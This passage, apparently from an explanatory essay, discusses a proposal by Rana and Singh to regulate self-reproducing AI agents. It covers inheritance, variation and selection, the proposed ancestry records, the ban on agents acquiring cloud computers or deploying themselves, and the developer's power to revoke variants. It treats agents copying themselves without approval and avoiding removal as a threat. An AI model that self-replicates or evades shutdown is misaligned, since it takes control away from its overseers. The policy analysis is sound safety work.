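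- Its prompts, memories, tools or weights persist and can be inherited.
- It can vary these, for example by rewriting its prompts or merging models.
- Something selects among the variants, such as a benchmark, user engagement or the ability to avoid removal.
- It has access to an outside environment, such as a web browser, cloud computers or robots.

Rana and Singh would also require developers of high-impact agents to keep records of ancestry, including changes to models, prompts, memories and tools. They would forbid agents to acquire cloud computers or deploy themselves without supervision, and would require that developers be able to revoke any variant. These rules address the weakness of public weights because a developer could revoke a variant without every holder's cooperation. They would be hard to apply to files that people have already downloaded.

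Only some of the five properties help show who is in control. The Darwin Gödel Machine has inheritance, variation and selection, but a breeder's herd has them too. Copying without approval and access to outside resources are better signs of an ecosystem, because agents with both can reproduce without anyone's permission. Rana and Singh call for measurable thresholds, but those they list are prohibitions and requirements without numbers. A regulator could base a numerical threshold on how many of a system's new copies started without a person's approval, and how many of those its developer could still shut down.
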